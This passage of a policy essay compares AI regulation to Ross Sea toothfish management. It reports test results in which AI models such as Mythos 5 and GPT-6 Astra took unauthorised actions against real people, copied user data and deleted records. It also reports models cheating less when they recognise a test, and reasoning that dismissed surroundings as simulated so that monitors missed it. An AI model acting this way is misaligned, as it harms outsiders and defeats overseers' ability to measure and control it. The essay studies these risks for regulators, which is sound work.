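| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

A regulator who judged Mythos 5 by Opus 4.8, or GPT-6 Astra by GPT-5.5, would have badly underestimated the danger. The weaker models' low scores partly reflected a lack of opportunity or skill. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not attack, the reasons they wrote down were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm to outsiders. So a small model's clean record may only show that it was not capable enough to misbehave.

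Larger models don't always behave worse than smaller ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models from the same families and found no consistent effect of size on behaviour. Some larger models explored their tools more thoroughly and found loopholes to exploit, while others recognised an ethical problem that the smaller model had missed.

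Researchers can get some warning from the training data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, gave 17 existing models extra training on 32 datasets and checked for 16 kinds of failure. They built a forecaster that has an AI model read the data before training starts. If one case led to a failure and another didn't, the forecaster rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested it on models stronger than any it had learned from.

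It also did better than a simpler forecaster that was given the results of training weaker models on the same data. An evaluation plan should therefore give the regulator's scientists access to the training data as well as smaller models. But the experiments covered only short additional training and multiple-choice tests, and Chen and colleagues think the forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide training.

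Better methods become available after training. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted how often the successor misbehaved. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but for one kind of cheating they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

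Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. This supports taking small steps between models, because one model's record is a fair guide to the next when the two are similar.

Rare failures are also easier to estimate from a finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that uses a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of harmful behaviour across about 1,000 times as many. A regulator would otherwise need three million trials to rule out a one-in-a-million failure, and this method could reduce that number. But all these methods need the finished model, so they can inform decisions about its use or release, not about whether to train it.

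### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas toothfish do not change their behaviour because a scientist is counting them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that models can often recognise tests and that larger models are better at it. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

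This makes improvements hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models in the table attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at detecting the test.

A small experiment suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour a lot. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt mentioned that the task measured its behaviour. The same sentence reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

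Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that a task was a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that a model may misbehave in a test because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

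A biased measurement can still be useful if the bias is stable. Crews in the Ross Sea miss about three in ten tags, and analysts correct for this. But the bias in AI tests can make one model look better than it is and not another, and it may change with the next version, so a regulator can't apply a standard correction.

More realistic tests help. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real use. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, which are private. An observer on a longliner, by contrast, can examine the same fish as the crew. To give AI evaluators similar access, a regulator would have to let evaluators working inside the company see usage records under supervision.

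For now, then, small steps in training give decent information about abilities and much poorer information about behaviour.

### Limiting harm during the trial

A tonnage cap limits damage directly. Even when vessels exceeded the northern Ross Sea catch limit, they caught only a few hundred tonnes too much. A compute cap limits the computation used to train a model, but not what the finished model does.

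In July 2026, AISI ran one security exercise 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards to see what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

Its investigation found that no real-world harm resulted, but in several cases only because individual people were vigilant. General security monitoring raised the alarm, not any system for watching the test. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

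Anthropic has described four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, the model copied a company's user data and deleted records. Testing before release had not led Anthropic to expect misconduct this serious.

These cases are the best evidence against the premise that harm during a trial is limited. Nobody could have calculated in advance how much damage one of these runs might do, or to whom. An agent with internet access can affect people unconnected with the test, and the damage doesn't depend in any simple way on how much compute training used.

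The best reply is that the failures came from the test conditions. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests.

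Safe testing of this kind is possible. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI tested the model before release in a completely simulated environment, which put no one at risk. AISI found that the model attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

Isolation makes the test less realistic, though. In 89% of runs in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it received as fabricated. The model may behave differently when it believes the results are real. Fishery managers face a milder version of this problem, since a smaller catch does less harm but gives a less precise estimate. They can calculate how much precision they lose, but nobody can yet calculate the equivalent loss from isolating an AI model.

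A regulator could start with complete isolation and then allow limited access to the outside world, with a monitor that blocks dangerous actions immediately. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because that reasoning repeatedly described the model's surroundings as simulated. So the regulator should not rely on a monitor that accepts a model's explanations without checking them.

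### Undoing a mistake

Harm from AI training can be much easier to reverse than harm from fishing, as long as the developer controls every copy of the model. Marbled rockcod around South Georgia are still scarce more than fifty years after two seasons of heavy fishing. A developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own computers can switch it off the same day and delete the weights. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after incidents with long tasks, then rebuilt its safeguards.

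Once someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, no authority can recall the model. A depleted stock may grow back if vessels leave it alone, but copies of a model can remain in use indefinitely. The model's safeguards may not last. AISI studied published models that work with proteins and found that removing dangerous material from the training data was effective, but that this protection might not survive further training by somebody else.

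Even deleting a private model does not reverse what it has already done. Outsiders may still hold information it took, and smaller models may have been trained on its outputs. The developer also knows how to rebuild it. A company might resist deleting a model that cost billions of dollars, so a regulator may have to settle for locking it away until better safeguards exist.

Another difference is that postponing a decision leaves an unfished stock in the sea but gives thieves longer to copy a trained model. Assuming a 1% chance of theft each month, the chance over an eight-month review is about 7.7% (1 − 0.99^8). The regulator should therefore check a company's security before allowing the training run, and allow publication of the weights only as the last step.

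### Observing vessels and data centres

CCAMLR estimates in *Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing* that illegal fishing for toothfish in the 1990s took more than six times the catch that authorised vessels reported. A precautionary limit on the legal fleet does little for a stock when illegal vessels take that much.

CCAMLR has since begun tracking and inspecting vessels, publishing lists of those that fish illegally, and requiring documents that trace toothfish through the trade. It also relies on onboard observers. The Russian fisheries institute VNIRO (2026) reports that the Russian longliner Alpha Crux carried one observer from Russia and one from South Africa in the Ross Sea in 2025/26.

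COLTO, an association of legal toothfish companies, considers illegal fishing almost eliminated. Its members benefit if people believe this. CCAMLR no longer publishes official figures, so COLTO's figures since 2011 are its own estimates from market prices and surveillance. Boat owners can also be hard to trace. Seafood New Zealand complained in *Illegal toothfishing* about two boats registered in Equatorial Guinea, probably as a front for unidentified owners.

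Large AI companies are easier to watch than ships in some ways. Their data centres do not move, and only a few firms make the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. According to the paper, tracking chips would probably be more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors could monitor power use, heat and network traffic from outside. They could also restrict connections between chips so that the chips could answer users' questions but not train a large model together.

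Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing, and a developer could spread a secret training run across many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 5,000 chips as an example size for such a site. With Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, one site would reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Twenty such sites would need nearly ten months to reach 10^27 FLOP, even if slow connections between them caused no delay. So a low cap may be safer, but it is much easier to break in secret.

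A national rule for companies that already declare their work would not need all of this. The regulator could place evaluators inside the companies and read their training records, which would give it better information about them than CCAMLR has about many vessels. It would not have this information about anyone who trains in secret.

But access to records does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Anthropic had evidence of a January 2026 intrusion by its own model for seven months before finding it in August. The company's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the intrusion. It then searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

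### Deciding in time

Governments in CCAMLR have six months between the deadline for plans and the start of the Ross Sea season to review both the previous season and the plans for the next one. CCAMLR's 2025 *Report of the Meeting of the Standing Committee on Implementation and Compliance* lists individual compliance issues over about 75 pages. This process is quick enough for the fishery because the fish grow slowly, taking ten years to reach a metre.

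AI developers work much faster. Williams and colleagues studied four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every ten weeks. At that rate, a model submitted for a six-month review would have two successors before the review ended. Research findings also go out of date quickly. peralice wrote that telling models about a test did not stop them cheating, and Fable 5.2 contradicted this four days later.

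However, the interval between releases can change, unlike the growth rate of toothfish. Companies release models often partly because they don't have to wait for anyone. Under an exploratory rule, a developer couldn't train a larger model until reviewers had considered the last one, so the evidence would still apply to its most advanced system when they decided. The rule would therefore work even if the review took longer than ten weeks, as long as the delay was tolerable.

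Recent investigations give some idea of how long that would be. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, allows eight weeks for a first investigation of Anthropic's incidents and can be extended. With Anthropic's help, AISI published an analysis of the model's behaviour 87 days after discovering its own incident. The 90 days' notice in the draft rule is probably long enough to study a known problem, but finding problems nobody has thought to look for may take far longer.

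A regulator with permanent staff could also start each review as soon as a company had results, rather than waiting for an annual meeting of governments. But it can only slow the companies it has power over. If a foreign rival keeps releasing models every ten weeks, there will be pressure to relax a national rule, however good the regulator's reviews are.

### Who benefits from data and delay

Fishing companies supply data because they can't return next season without it. A developer would have a similar reason to cooperate, since it would need results before it could train a larger model. But unlike a fishing company, a leading developer may not want anyone to train one.

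Suppose two companies each plan to spend $5 billion on their next model, mainly to win customers from each other. If a rule holds both back, each saves $5 billion and keeps selling its current model. The leader also keeps its lead, so it would have reason to supply evidence slowly and keep the exploratory label, much as a fleet content with a small catch has no need for a stock assessment. It could even advertise government supervision as a sign of safety.

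A company also gains when only its rival has to wait, because the rival's customers may switch to it. It might press for stricter tests of the rival's methods, or raise doubts that take months to settle. Companies should therefore be able to submit evidence about a competitor but not take part in the decision. Permits that expire, like those in the South Pacific, would discourage a developer from stalling on its own evidence.

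Some leading companies already favour slower progress. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that the industry can't responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic supports coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace. These positions could benefit the companies commercially, but both have also published embarrassing accounts of their own models' behaviour. Whatever their motives, a regulator should check whether the details of any rule favour the companies that asked for it.

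### Smaller rivals and lost benefits

The draft rule would probably favour the leaders even if nobody abused it. Suppose company A has an evaluated model trained with 10^27 FLOP, company B has one trained with 10^26, and each may triple its training compute every eight months. After two years, each could have increased its compute 27-fold, so A would still be ten times ahead. Without the rule, B could have tried to catch up in a single training run.

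Evaluation costs also burden small companies more. A full evaluation costing $10 million would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to that of a $50 million run. Anderljung and colleagues had a similar worry about licences.

Sharing evidence would reduce the problem. A newcomer to the Ross Sea benefits from decades of fish tagging by others. Similarly, an AI regulator could let developer B skip the intermediate steps if B used methods already covered by developer A's evaluations, then test B's finished model before anyone used it. But A would have to tell the regulator a good deal about how it trains its models, and the regulator would have to accept somewhat more risk to keep the market open.

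The public would also lose benefits while it waited. Most fish left in the sea this year will still be there next year, and some will have bred. A delayed AI system can still be useful when it arrives, but not to someone who has died of a disease it would have helped to cure. Existing models would remain available under the draft, so the public would lose only what a better model would have added, but that could be a lot if AI is speeding up medical research.

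The value of the delay depends on how much risk the review removes. Suppose an eight-month delay costs the public $200 billion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The delay is then worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% should still oppose the rule if they expect reviewers to approve almost everything, while someone who puts it at 3% could support the rule if they expect reviewers to catch most of the danger.
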